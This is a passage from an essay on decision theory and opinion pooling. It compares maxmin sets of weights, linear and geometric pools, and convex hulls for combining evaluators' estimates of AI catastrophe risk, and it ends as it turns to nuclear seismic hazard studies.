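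She can get to the same value without seeing the experts' sets at all. Each expert applies maxmin to his or her own set and reports only the bottom line, Ji(f), which is the worst expected utility of f over Ci. The decision maker averages these valuations and takes the lowest average that her weights allow:

J0(f) = min over λ in Λ of Σ λi Ji(f).

Crès and colleagues prove that the two methods always give the same result. For any weights, the average is lowest when each expert's probability is the worst one for f in that expert's set, because no weight is negative and the choice from one expert's set doesn't restrict the choice from another's.

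In the earlier release decision, full release is worth 3 − 100p and restricted release is worth 1 − 15p. Suppose one evaluator puts p between 0.1% and 1% and another puts it between 2% and 5%. Their worst-case valuations of full release are 2 and −2. If the company gives the more worried evaluator between 25% and 50% of the weight, the lowest weighted average of these valuations is 0. Pooling the two ranges with the same weights gives 0.575% to 3%, and at 3% full release is again worth 0. Restricted release has a worst-case value of 0.55 by either method, so the company chooses it.

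The weights in the formula for J0 can also be read as probabilities. The decision maker can act as if exactly one expert is right, with λi as the probability that it is expert i. Λ is then her set of probability distributions over which expert is right, and she applies maxmin to that set.

A panel could therefore report valuations instead of probabilities, and these would be enough for a company with these options and payoffs. But a regulator who counted a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 would have to ask the panel for new valuations, and so would the company if it thought of a new option. If the panel reported the sets of probabilities, either could calculate the new valuations without going back to the panel.

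Shared doubt and disagreement have different effects under this rule. If two evaluators both report a range of 0.1% to 5%, the pooled set is also 0.1% to 5%, whatever the weights. If one says exactly 0.1% and the other exactly 5%, and each gets between 40% and 60% of the weight, the pooled set is only 2.06% to 3.04%.

### What unanimity does and doesn't settle

A common argument for a pooling rule is that it respects unanimity. If every expert ranks one option at least as high as another, the decision maker should too. The linear pool meets this condition, because if every expert's expected utility is at least as high for option a as for option b, then so is any weighted average of their expected utilities.

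Crès and colleagues also note the converse. If a decision maker has a single probability function and shares the experts' utilities, she is sure to respect their unanimity, whatever those utilities are, only if her probabilities are a linear pool of theirs. Suppose evaluators A, B and C put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, but the company puts it at 6%. The company would pay 5.5 for insurance that pays 100 after a catastrophe, although all three evaluators think the policy is worth at most 5.

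The geometric pool can fail the test when there are more than two outcomes. In the earlier example, one evaluator gave a cyber catastrophe 5% and a biological catastrophe 0.1%, and the other gave the reverse, so both put the total at 5.1%. The geometric pool, after rescaling, gives a total of about 1.5%. Both evaluators would pay 3 for insurance that pays 100 after either catastrophe, but a company using the geometric pool would refuse it at that price.

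So unanimity rules out some averages, but it is no reason to prefer sets to averages. When every expert has a single probability function, a decision maker using maxmin respects unanimity exactly when her set lies inside the convex hull of those functions, and that set can have just one member. Her reason for keeping several weightings has to be doubt about which experts to trust.

Unanimity is an even weaker requirement when the experts themselves are unsure. In a counterexample from Crès and colleagues, expert 1 is sure only that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and expert 2 is sure only of the reverse. The decision maker gives state 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, the only value both experts allow. She never goes against a preference that both experts share, yet she is certain of the probability when each of them was quite unsure. She values every option as highly as the more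 optimistic expert does.

To exclude this, Crès and colleagues propose an axiom they call Expert Uncertainty Aversion. If every expert values f at least as highly as a weighted average of his or her valuations of some other options, then so does the decision maker. With two other options and equal weights, it reads

if Ji(f) ≥ ½ Ji(f1) + ½ Ji(f2) for every expert i, then J0(f) ≥ ½ J0(f1) + ½ J0(f2).

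The overconfident decision maker violates it. Let f1 pay 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, let f2 pay 1 in state 2 and nothing otherwise, and let f pay 0.25 for certain. Expert 1 values f1 at 0.5 and f2 at 0, and expert 2 does the reverse. Each expert's values for f1 and f2 average 0.25, so both find f just as good as that average. The decision maker values f1 and f2 at 0.5 each, so she finds f worse than their average of 0.5.

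The axiom doesn't require the same when the inequality is reversed. Suppose expert 1 is certain of state 1 and expert 2 of state 2. Each values one of the two bets at 1 and the other at 0, so each finds their average no worse than a sure 0.5. A decision maker who doesn't know which expert to believe may value both bets at 0 and prefer the sure 0.5. The axiom therefore allows disagreement among the experts to make her more cautious but not bolder.

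Crès and colleagues assume that the decision maker and the experts all use maxmin and share one utility function. They prove that she then satisfies the axiom exactly when the formula for J0 holds for some closed and convex set of weights Λ. But the axiom more or less assumes that she dislikes uncertainty about the experts, so it won't persuade someone who is content with a fixed average.

The theorem also doesn't always identify Λ. If all the experts agree, any weights give the same answer. The company would get 2.03% by weighting A, B and C equally, but also by giving about 39% of the weight to C, the rest to A and none to B. Someone who sees only the pooled figure can't tell whether the company ignored B.

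### Can the group leave someone's belief out?

Several other results on how a group should form its beliefs differ on whether it may disregard a member. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, and Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud (2013) also assume that everyone has the same utility function. Three more recent papers let values differ: *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer, 2016), *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016), and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025).

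| Work | Each person's beliefs | The group's beliefs | Can the group give someone no weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crès and colleagues | A set | Averages with weights from a set Λ | Yes |
| Hill | A set | The same, with one Λ for all possible opinions | Yes, but then always |
| Gajdos and Vergnaud | A set (two experts) | The same, with Λ centered on equal weights | No |
| Alon and Gayer | One probability function | A set within the convex hull | Yes, unless an extra condition holds |
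| Danan and colleagues | A set | A set within the overlap of the individual sets, or within their convex hull | Yes |
| Kurata and Nakamura | A set | A set with at least one average of every combination of individual beliefs | Sometimes |

Hill looks for a rule that works for any opinions the experts might report, while Crès and colleagues take one set of opinions as given. Hill requires unanimity and weak independence, under which the decision maker's valuation of an option depends only on how the experts value that option. These two conditions lead to the set-of-weights rule, with a unique Λ. Neither condition involves anyone's attitude to uncertainty about the experts.

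Hill's theorem needs at least three states, so it doesn't apply to estimates of a single yes-or-no event. With only harm and no harm, one can also value each option halfway between the experts' lowest and highest valuations. If each expert gives a single probability, this means using the midpoint of their range, which is 0.25 in both versions of the nine-against-one example and 2.55% for A, B and C. No fixed set of weights produces the midpoint, because the weight always goes to whoever gave the lowest and highest estimates. With three outcomes, the midpoints may not add up to 100%. If three experts are each certain of a different outcome, every outcome gets 50%, for a total of 150%. So it helps to have evaluators estimate several kinds of harm separately.

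Gajdos and Vergnaud's rule treats two experts symmetrically. As Crès and colleagues describe it, the weight on either expert can vary over an interval centered on one half. A decision maker with a wider interval puts more weight on whichever expert is more pessimistic about the option. Hill adds that the decision maker may also transform each expert's set before averaging.

Alon and Gayer assume that individuals have precise beliefs and that society uses maxmin. *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (Li, 2022) sets out the two unanimity conditions they use. Lottery Pareto covers choices that depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Likelihood Pareto requires society to consider one event at least as likely as another if every individual does. Together they imply that society's set of probabilities contains only weighted averages of individual beliefs.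 The set need not contain every such average, so in the nine-against-one example society could use only 0.4 and ignore the dissenter.

A third condition, Social Ambiguity Avoidance, prevents this. Suppose everyone agrees that a lottery has a 35% chance of winning. If even one expert thinks the warming is less likely than that, society must prefer a bet on the lottery to a bet on the warming. The same rule applies to bets *against* the warming, which the other nine experts give only a 60% chance of winning. Society's lowest probability is then 0.1 for warming and 0.6 for no warming, so its set must be the entire interval from 0.1 to 0.4. This interval includes every expert's estimate, but it would again be the same if only one expert, rather than nine, had said 0.4.

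Li derives the whole hull from a single condition, again assuming that society uses maxmin. The condition is that society must prefer f to g if, under some probability in the set, g is worse for everyone than f is under any probability in the set. In the release decision, full release is worth −2 at C's estimate and restricted release is worth at least 0.25 at all three estimates, so the company must prefer restricted release. The condition is so close to maxmin itself that it is unlikely to persuade anyone who would rather average.

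"Leaving someone out" can mean giving an expert no weight or excluding the expert's estimate from the final set. When the investor shares half the weight equally, every expert gets at least 5% of the total weight. Yet her set of 0.235 to 0.385 contains neither 0.1 nor 0.4, so she no longer considers any expert exactly right.

Danan and colleagues let individuals be unsure and compare policies by Bewley's unanimity rule. In their example, the French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming under a climate policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. If the European Commission has to respect every preference the two governments share, it may use only probabilities that both consider plausible, so 40% to 50%. If it has to respect shared preferences only where the governments also have the same values, it may use anything from 10% to 60%. Either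 way, it may pick a smaller set or a single number. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and only the weaker requirement would give any guidance.

The overlap from 40% to 50% is the kind of narrowing that Crès and colleagues criticize in their example of the two unsure experts. I think the disagreement depends on what the ranges mean, so a report should make clear which kind of range it contains.

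If each range reflects separate evidence that rules out everything outside it, someone who has both pieces of evidence should accept the overlap. But the overlap is no reason for confidence if the ranges only express how unsure each government feels.

Kurata and Nakamura look at cases where people withhold judgment. Under their condition, if no individual considers one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, would both gain 30 from a reform in state A and lose 70 in state B, so the reform breaks even if state A has a 70% probability. Ann puts that probability between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%. Neither considers the reform at least as good as the status quo. Yet the weaker requirement of Danan and colleagues would let society adopt 80% as its only probability and approve the reform.

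For choices on which tastes agree, Kurata and Nakamura prove that their condition holds exactly when, whichever probability function we pick from each person's set, society's set includes some weighted average of those we picked. If we pick 60% for Ann and 30% for Bob, for instance, society's set must include a probability between 30% and 60%.

This condition does more to preserve the experts' uncertainty than to ensure that each expert counts. If every expert gives one precise probability, there is only one combination, and any single weighted average satisfies the condition, even one that gives some expert no weight. The investor could use 0.4 alone and still satisfy it. The condition is more demanding when the experts report ranges. If it holds along with the weaker requirement of Danan and colleagues, and everyone has the same range, society must adopt that whole range.

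### When evaluators also differ in values

Pooling gets much harder when people disagree about how bad the outcomes are as well as how likely they are. Suppose two evaluators agree that releasing a model has a benefit of 3. One puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the loss at 1,000, and the other puts them at 5% and 20. Both expect a loss of 1 and a net gain of 2, so both recommend release. But if a company averages their probabilities and their losses with equal weights, it gets 2.55% and 510. The expected loss is then about 13, so the company holds the model back against the advice of both. If it used the same weights for probabilities and losses, it would follow their advice only if one evaluator had at least about 96% of the weight.

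Economists call agreement spurious unanimity when differences in beliefs and differences in tastes cancel out. Li mentions an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler about a duel, in which two people with opposite beliefs and opposite tastes can still favor the same choice.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that the problem is general. In the version given in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), no method of group choice can do all of the following:

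- maximize expected utility for some group belief and some group utility function;
- base the group belief only on the members' beliefs, and the group utility only on their utilities;
- never choose an option when everyone prefers another;
- keep any one member from dictating the group belief.

Philippe Mongin reached a related result in 1995. Danan and colleagues summarize this work as showing that, when people's tastes differ, a group that maximizes expected utility can respect unanimity only if all the members it gives any weight have the same beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura list a 1989 paper by Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish among results of this kind.

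Letting the group have a set of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Danan and colleagues prove that if individuals have precise beliefs and sufficiently different tastes, a group that respects all their shared preferences must also have a precise belief. If no two members have the same belief, the group must adopt one member's preferences. The problem is worse under rules such as maxmin, where it can be impossible to respect unanimous preferences even when everyone has the same set of probabilities.

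Kurata and Nakamura's other example helps explain why a common set isn't enough. Ann and Bob now both put the probability of state A between 20% and 80%, but the reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. Ann can't say the status quo is at least as good, because at 80% she would expect to gain 10 from the reform. Bob can't say so either, because at 20% he would expect to gain 10. They agree only because they use opposite ends of the same range. If society had to follow them, it couldn't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, even though the reform leaves them a combined 40 worse off in either state.

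The usual solution is to respect unanimity only where people agree on values or on probabilities. For a panel of evaluators, that means asking for the probability of a stated harm instead of a recommendation, and letting whoever is responsible for the decision set the payoffs. The company will then sometimes overrule a unanimous panel, as in the example with losses of 1,000 and 20. That seems acceptable, since the evaluator who fears a loss of 1,000 would oppose release if they accepted the other evaluator's probability of 5%. A harder problem is that evaluators may let their values affect the probabilities they report, and no pooling rule can detect that.

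### Who should choose the weights, and when

Crès and colleagues point out that the set of weights Λ can reflect both what the decision maker knows about the experts' reliability and how much she dislikes uncertainty. Two companies with the same panel and the same information about it could reasonably choose different sets. Evaluators and outside reviewers can help judge reliability, for example by stating who had access to the model and whose tests are out of date. The company's board or a regulator should decide how cautious to be. Anyone who averages the estimates before publishing them decides both how to weigh the experts' reliability and how cautious to be on behalf of every reader.

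If a company chooses the weights after seeing the estimates, it can often get the answer it wants. Suppose it uses maxmin on the estimates of A, B and C, and its only restriction is a cap on C's weight. With a cap of one third, the highest pooled estimate is about 2.33%, and full release narrowly beats restricted release. With a cap of 40%, the highest is 2.6%, and restricted release wins. Either cap would sound reasonable in a report. The company should therefore publish its weights, or a formula for them, before the evaluators report. This fits Hill's version of the rule, in which Λ stays the same whatever the experts say.

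Fixed weights have a drawback, however, because events can show that an expert was less reliable than the decision maker thought. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, gives an example with a disease. Alice puts the probability of no outbreak at 90% and of a mild one at 10%, while Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. When an outbreak occurs, Alice has to believe that it is mild, and Bob still believes that it is severe. Averaging their new opinions with equal weights gives a 50% probability of a mild outbreak. Averaging their original opinions the same way and then updating gives only about 9%, because Alice had considered any outbreak unlikely.

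The same correction works for a set of weightings. In each one, the company multiplies every expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to total 100%. If Alice's weight ranged from 40% to 60% before the outbreak, it ranges from about 6% to 13% afterward. The company can announce this formula in advance too, so that the weights change with the evidence rather than the company's preferences.

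Evaluators have no track record of this kind for AI catastrophes. A company could score them on predictions of more frequent events, such as whether the next model passes a particular hacking test. But an evaluator who predicts test results well may still be wrong about how often misuse leads to catastrophe, which is what A, B and C disagree about.

With so little information, one might decide not to discount any expert. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong suggest something similar for a planner who knows that people's beliefs are distorted but doesn't know the true probabilities. Their planner applies a unanimity rule like Bewley's to the whole convex hull of those beliefs. As *Robust Social Planning* (2025) notes, this leaves some policies unranked.

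## Stewart and Ojea Quintana's proposal to keep every weighted average

A planner who doesn't know which experts to trust has one reason to keep the whole convex hull of their estimates. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (online 2017, in print 2018), the philosophers Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana give another reason, which doesn't depend on ignorance about the experts. They argue that the hull can be the right way to represent a group's opinion even when every member has a single, precise probability.

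For Stewart and Ojea Quintana, the opinion of evaluators A, B and C as a group is the whole range from 0.1% to 5%, and nobody has to choose weights. They see no good reason why the group should have a precise probability just because its members do. Earlier writers on pooling mostly assumed that it should, since a group's opinion ought to take the same form as its members' opinions.

### Common ground at the start of an inquiry

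The argument comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished the consensus people may reach at the end of an inquiry, because the evidence convinced them, from the consensus they can reach at the start, by keeping the beliefs they share and suspending judgment on the rest. For example, two evaluators who disagree about whether a model had detected that it was in a test can begin by assuming neither answer. They then believe less than either did before, but neither has assumed an answer that the other disputes.

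It is less obvious how to suspend judgment between probabilities, because they are not true or false in the way beliefs are. According to Levi, people suspend judgment between several probabilities when they rule none of them out for calculating expected values. The set leaves out the probabilities that all the members agree to exclude. A, B and C, for example, agree that the probability is not below 0.1% or above 5%.

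The mean of 2.03% is not common ground in this sense, because none of the three holds it. It didn't come from an inquiry either, because nobody ran an experiment or found new evidence to get it. In a 1985 passage that Stewart and Ojea Quintana quote, Levi wrote that if a consensus must be a single probability function, people can reach it only by "revolution, conversion, voting, bargaining or some other psychological or social process".

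This argument is in slight tension with using the convex hull. If 2.03% is objectionable because no evaluator holds it, so is nearly every other member of the set, and one could say that the three evaluators agree in rejecting 3.7%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana raise this problem themselves. They reply, again following Levi, that weighted averages are possible resolutions of the dispute, and that people who suspend judgment shouldn't exclude a possible resolution in advance. That is a reason to keep 2.03% in the set, but it also means that the set is more than a record of what the evaluators already agree on.

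Stewart and Ojea Quintana concede that a group may adopt an average as a compromise when it has to act, but they deny that the compromise represents a shared view. By this standard, a report can give 2% as the average of the evaluators' estimates, but not as an estimate the evaluators share.

### Conditions that a pool might meet

Their second argument is mathematical. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed many conditions for a good pooling rule, and five of them matter most here:

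- *Unanimity*: if all members have the same probabilities for everything, so does the group.
- *Marginalization*: the group gets the same probability for an event whether it drops finer distinctions before pooling or after. This amounts to saying that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.
- *External Bayesianity*: when all members receive the same evidence and agree on how strongly it counts, it makes no difference whether they update before or after pooling.
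- *Individualwise Bayesianity*: if one member learns something before pooling, the result is the same as if the whole group had learned it afterward.
- *Independence preservation*: if every member thinks that two events are independent, so does the group.

| Condition | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marginalization | Yes | No | Yes |
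| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | No |
| Independence preservation | No | No | No |

Linear pooling avoids these failures when one member gets all the weight. Such a dictatorship satisfies external Bayesianity and preserves independence because the group adopts that member's probabilities.

The geometric pool fails marginalization because of its rescaling step. In the earlier example of a cyber and a biological catastrophe, rescaling turned an agreed total of 5.1% into about 1.5%. Pooling over two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, would have given 5.1%. So the pooled risk depends on how finely someone divides the harms.

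No single-valued pool except a dictatorship can meet unanimity, marginalization and external Bayesianity together, at least when there are three or more mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose every member gives some event a probability of 5%. Marginalization means the pooled probability can't depend on anything else they believe, so it must be the same as if they agreed about everything. Unanimity requires it to be 5% in that case. The pool must therefore preserve agreement about each event separately. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that only linear pools do this while also meeting marginalization. But Madansky had shown in 1964 that a linear pool's result depends on whether members update before or after pooling, unless one member has all the weight or the members happen to agree about how likely the evidence was or what it implies.

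The convex hull avoids the conflict. Its range for an event runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, so it depends only on those estimates. It also handles updating. Updating a weighted average gives a weighted average of the evaluators' updated probabilities, but with different weights. This is a problem for a single average, whose weights are supposed to stay fixed. The hull contains the averages for every weighting, so updating it gives the same set as updating each evaluator's probabilities first and then taking the hull.

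Stewart and Ojea Quintana also claim that it is hard to imagine a fairer representation of a group than one that includes every opinion and every compromise. The nine experts who agreed in the warming example might dispute that, since the hull doesn't reflect how many experts hold each opinion.

### Averaging before or after the evidence

The order of updating and averaging can make a large difference. Suppose two evaluators put the probability of the same event at 1% and 20%. Both then see a test result that they agree is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. Updating multiplies each evaluator's odds by ten. The first evaluator's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, or 9.2%, and the second's go from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71.4%. The equal-weight average of these probabilities is 40.3%.

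If the evaluators average first, they start from 10.5%. Multiplying the odds by ten then gives 54.0%.

| Report | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight linear pool | 54.0% | 40.3% |
| Equal-weight geometric pool | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Convex hull | 9.2% to 71.4% | 9.2% to 71.4% |

A company that acts only when the probability exceeds 50% would act on the first average but not the second, even though the evaluators, their estimates and the evidence are the same. If it used the highest estimate in the set, it would act in either case.

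*Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, by Stewart and Ojea Quintana, collects several reasons to want a rule that gives the same result whichever order the group pools and updates in. Without one, whoever controls when the evidence comes out can manipulate the result by choosing between 40% and 54%. A group whose pooled opinion fails to update in the standard way can also be offered a series of bets, some before the evidence and some after, on which it is sure to lose overall. And with such a rule, nobody has to decide which order is correct.

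Elkin and Pettigrew find the condition less compelling. They think it natural to give more weight to whoever had considered the evidence more likely beforehand, as in the earlier example of Alice, Bob and the outbreak. Here, the evaluator who started at 20% had considered the test result about 2.6 times as likely as the other had. If the weights shift in that evaluator's favor to match, from 50:50 to about 28:72, averaging after the evaluators update also gives 54%. So the order matters only if the weights stay fixed. This is a good defense of the linear pool, although whoever publishes the average must keep revising the weights.

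The hull therefore has the advantage of needing no such bookkeeping. This advantage extends to some other ways of learning, such as imaging, a rule from the philosopher David Lewis that moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the nearest one that remains. Convex pooling commutes with both imaging and ordinary updating. Of the two, linear pooling commutes only with imaging, and geometric pooling only with ordinary updating.

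The evaluators in the example agreed on the tenfold figure, but in practice evaluators often disagree about how much a test result means. The hull is still the same in both orders if each evaluator has stated in advance how likely the result was with and without the event, and the group pools those probabilities too. A report that contains only an interval for the probability of catastrophe doesn't include the probabilities needed to do this.

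### More evaluators, wider set

The set's main drawback is that adding evaluators can widen it but never narrow it. If a third evaluator joins the two at 1% and 20% and says 5%, the set stays the same, and if the third says 40%, it roughly doubles in width. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, objected to this behavior for experts who themselves report ranges. He wrote that, intuitively, a larger panel should at least sometimes produce a more precise answer. He also complained that the set leaves no room to give better-informed experts more weight. In his alternative, experts state how much of a limited stake they would bet at various odds, and those who stake more count for more.

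Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that one can't judge a pooling rule without saying what it is for. If the aim is to find common ground, a larger group will naturally have less of it. Members should reduce their uncertainty through inquiry, by updating on shared evidence, and not by pooling. An outsider who wants to learn from the experts should instead treat each report as evidence, ask how likely the expert was to give it if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and update her own probability accordingly.

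The distinction is sound, but many readers of a risk report are in the outsider's position. They want to know how worried to be, and a tenth careful evaluator ought to help them. But averaging does not treat reports as evidence either. Elkin and Pettigrew cite David Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dose and learns that an equally good colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. The doctor should probably become more than 97% sure, but every weighted average, and therefore the entire hull, lies between 96% and 97%.

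Private evidence raises a similar problem. Suppose only the evaluator at 1% sees the test result. She moves to 9.2%, her colleague stays at 20%, and the hull runs from 9.2% to 20%. If both had seen the result, the hull would run from 9.2% to 71.4%. The hull therefore fails individualwise Bayesianity. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this a merit because evidence that only one member has is not yet common ground.

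A reader who wants all the evidence to count will see this as a defect. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate a different rule with an example in which two people with the same initial opinions watch different tosses of one coin. Taj sees 20 heads in 100 tosses, and Ursula sees 80 in 200. Geometric pooling of their updated opinions gives the result appropriate to 50 heads in 150 tosses, half the number they saw. *Multiplicative* pooling, which multiplies the probabilities together and rescales them without taking a root, uses all 300 tosses, but it counts the shared starting point twice. Two evaluators who both say 1% would get a pooled probability of about 0.01%, unless someone corrects for the starting point they share.

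The effect of extreme opinions is harder to justify by the purpose of pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew note that a single expert with unsupported views can stretch the group's range to about 0.01 to 0.99, which is almost uninformative. Stewart and Ojea Quintana answer that groups often don't seek consensus with people they consider badly informed. The problem then becomes whom to include. If a panel may drop members for outlying estimates, it can make the range as narrow as it likes. Keeping those members and narrowing the set of weights would at least show that the panel had discounted their estimates.

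### Averages that invent a correlation

Averaging can also remove an agreement about how events are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two events, which here can be the failures of two safeguards. Two evaluators both think the failures are independent, but one puts the probability of each failure at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. They therefore put the probability that both safeguards fail at 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, or 27.8%. The average probability of each failure is 1/2, so if the failures were independent, both would happen with probability 1/4. Under the averaged probabilities, one safeguard's failure therefore makes the other's more likely, which neither evaluator believes.

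This supports Levi's complaint about averages, but it also counts against the hull, which contains that average and many others like it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that a weaker kind of independence survives, in which learning that the first safeguard has failed is irrelevant to the set as a whole. Before anyone learns about the first safeguard, the group's range for the failure of the second runs from 1/3 to 2/3. Learning that the first has failed shifts individual members of the set but leaves the range unchanged.

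Lehrer and Wagner considered the loss harmless, but Elkin and Pettigrew disagree. They describe a couple, Bill and Sue, who average their opinions about a coin toss and the weather. A bookmaker buys four bets from them, one on each combination of heads or tails with rain or no rain, each paying $1,000 if it wins. Bill and Sue set some of the prices from their average opinion about the combinations and others by multiplying their average opinions about the coin and the rain. They collect $947.50 in total and are certain to pay out $1,000. But they lose money only because they use both methods at once. A linear pool is a coherent probability function, so if they took all four prices from it, nobody could exploit them this way, though the prices would reflect a correlation that neither believes in.

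A simple remedy is to report only the original probability functions, without the averages. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that this smaller set preserves independence and keeps the other advantages of the hull, including unanimity, marginalization and external Bayesianity. They worked with the hull because it is customary and say their case doesn't depend on it. As in the release decision, leaving out the averages doesn't affect the maxmin choice, although it can affect the choice under E-admissibility. A panel that assesses several safeguards therefore has good reason to publish each evaluator's joint estimates. Readers can calculate the averages from these estimates, but they can't tell from a range which members of the hull an evaluator actually held.

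### When evidence makes the set wider

The test result in the order-of-updating example widened the set from 19 percentage points to 62. This is less alarming than it looks, because stronger evidence would have narrowed the set. Evidence that both evaluators read the same way leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged, so the gap in percentage points is largest when their probabilities lie on either side of 50%. A result a thousand times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not would have moved them to 91.0% and 99.6%, and strong evidence in the other direction would have moved both close to zero.

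Dilation, which came up earlier with Ellsberg's urn, is stranger when the set widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a puzzle of Roger White's that works well with two people. One gives a claim 10% and the other gives it 90%. Someone who knows the answer takes a fair coin, writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side, and writes the other on the tails side. Paint hides which side is which. Before the toss, both people put the probability of heads at 50%, so the set for heads contains only that number.

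The coin lands with the claim showing. This is the heads side if the claim is true and the tails side if it is false. The probability of heads is now the probability of the claim, so the two people give 10% and 90%. If the denial had shown, they would have given 90% and 10%. Either way, the set of probabilities for heads, which had contained only 50%, now runs from 10% to 90%. The equal-weight average stays at 50%.

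White thinks this reveals a flaw in using sets. If you know that your range for heads will be 10% to 90% after the toss whatever happens, it seems that it should be 10% to 90% already. The usual answer is that both outcomes give the same range, but with different people at each end. The first person ends at 10% in one case and 90% in the other, which average to the 50% she started with, and the second person does the reverse. Neither has updated unreasonably. The wider set reflects the fact that the toss has linked the question of heads to a question on which they disagree, which the average hides.

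The problem still affects decisions. Under maxmin, the pair would pay $40 before the toss for a bet that returns $100 on heads, but would refuse the same bet after seeing either side. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that updating can increase imprecision in the short run. They claim only that updating can also reduce imprecision and that, unlike averaging, it does so through learning.

A set that begins at total ignorance is worse off, because it never narrows at all. Tenfold evidence turns a probability p into

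10p / (1 + 9p).

If p is 0 or 1, the evidence leaves it unchanged. Any value q in between is the result of starting from q / (10 − 9q). So if the set contains every probability from 0 to 1 before the evidence, it still does afterward, and the same argument works for evidence of any finite strength. Philosophers call this lack of change belief inertia.

The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by this, because someone who claims to know nothing at all has no grounds to object to learning nothing. He noted that sets just short of total ignorance can behave reasonably. For instance, a set from 1% to 99% shrinks to between 91% and 100% after evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Susanna Rinard draws the stronger conclusion that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to discard members of the set that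 gave the evidence an extremely low probability, though nobody has fully worked out the details.

A panel's estimates are unlikely to span the whole range from 0 to 1, but the panel could easily show a milder form of inertia. If one evaluator says exactly zero and another says 20%, evidence that favors the risk by a likelihood ratio of 1,000 moves the hull to between 0 and 99.6%. The lower end stays at zero however strong the evidence is, so an evaluator who means "negligible" should give a small positive number.

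### Prices that nobody regrets

Lee Elkin defends the set on practical grounds in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* (2021). He compares linear pooling with what he calls opinion agglomeration, which combines the members' sets of probabilities and takes the convex hull of the result. When each member has one precise probability, opinion agglomeration is the same as Stewart and Ojea Quintana's rule.

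Elkin judges linear pooling and the hull by a condition called No Regrets. For a bet that pays $1, the group's lowest probability is the most it will pay, and its highest probability is the least it will accept to sell. The condition requires that no member expect the group to lose money at those prices. For example, if two members put an event's probability at 1% and 20%, a group that averages them will buy or sell a bet that pays $100 on the event for $10.50. The first member expects the group to lose $9.50 if it buys, and the second expects the same loss if it sells. A group that uses the hull buys for at most $1 and sells for at least $20, so neither member expects a loss. Elkin shows that linear pooling fails the condition whenever members disagree. To meet even a weaker version, which covers only buying or only selling, a group that pools linearly would have to adopt one member's opinion.

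Elkin illustrates this with a couple looking at a used car. One partner thinks it is worth the $10,000 asking price and the other thinks $6,000. They compromise, pay $8,000, and then learn from a neighbor who appraises cars that it was worth at most $6,000. But the story supports caution only because the pessimist was right. If the car had been worth $10,000, a couple who refused to pay more than $6,000 would have missed a bargain. Elkin acknowledges that people can regret *not* betting, but sets this aside as a different kind of regret, which they feel only once they know the outcome. But even before anyone knows the outcome, the optimist expects to lose by walking away. The condition favors the rule that trades less because it counts bad trades and ignores missed ones.

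Elkin also cites an experiment by Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian, in which pairs of people offered less than individuals did for a bet on an urn of unknown composition. This suggests that real groups behave somewhat like the agglomeration rule, but not that they should. The analogy with AI risk is weakest on the most important point, the consequences of declining to act. Elkin's group can decline to trade at any price between $1 and $20 and lose nothing, but a company's decision to withhold a model can carry risks of its own.

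Elkin assumes convexity, which keeps the averages in the set, for mathematical convenience, but he gives a case where it would be wrong. If a group learns that a coin's bias toward heads is exactly 0.6 or exactly 0.7, the set should contain those two values and nothing between them.

He and Pettigrew take the same position in their survey. On their list of conditions, which includes No Regrets, the hull fails only independence preservation, and the set of original opinions satisfies them all. Yet they don't recommend either for every purpose. They call both sets "too inclusive" when a member's opinion deserves little weight, and they know of no settled way to fix this. There are also accuracy arguments for the linear pool, while nobody yet has a fully satisfactory way to score the accuracy of a set. They conclude that "no strategy does everything" and that people should choose a rule based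 on how they want to use the result.

They suggest using the set to check how far a conclusion depends on whom one believes. In the order-of-updating example, the test result raised every probability in the hull, so the evaluators can agree that it was bad news. But whether the event is now more likely than not still depends on which of them is right.

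## How nuclear and climate assessors reported expert disagreement

In 1989, two large studies estimated earthquake hazard at US nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electric utilities' research body, did the other. The studies' mean hazards differed significantly for most sites, but their medians were much closer. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) wrote in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the gap between the means caused "considerable consternation" because it mattered for policy and nobody could fully explain it.

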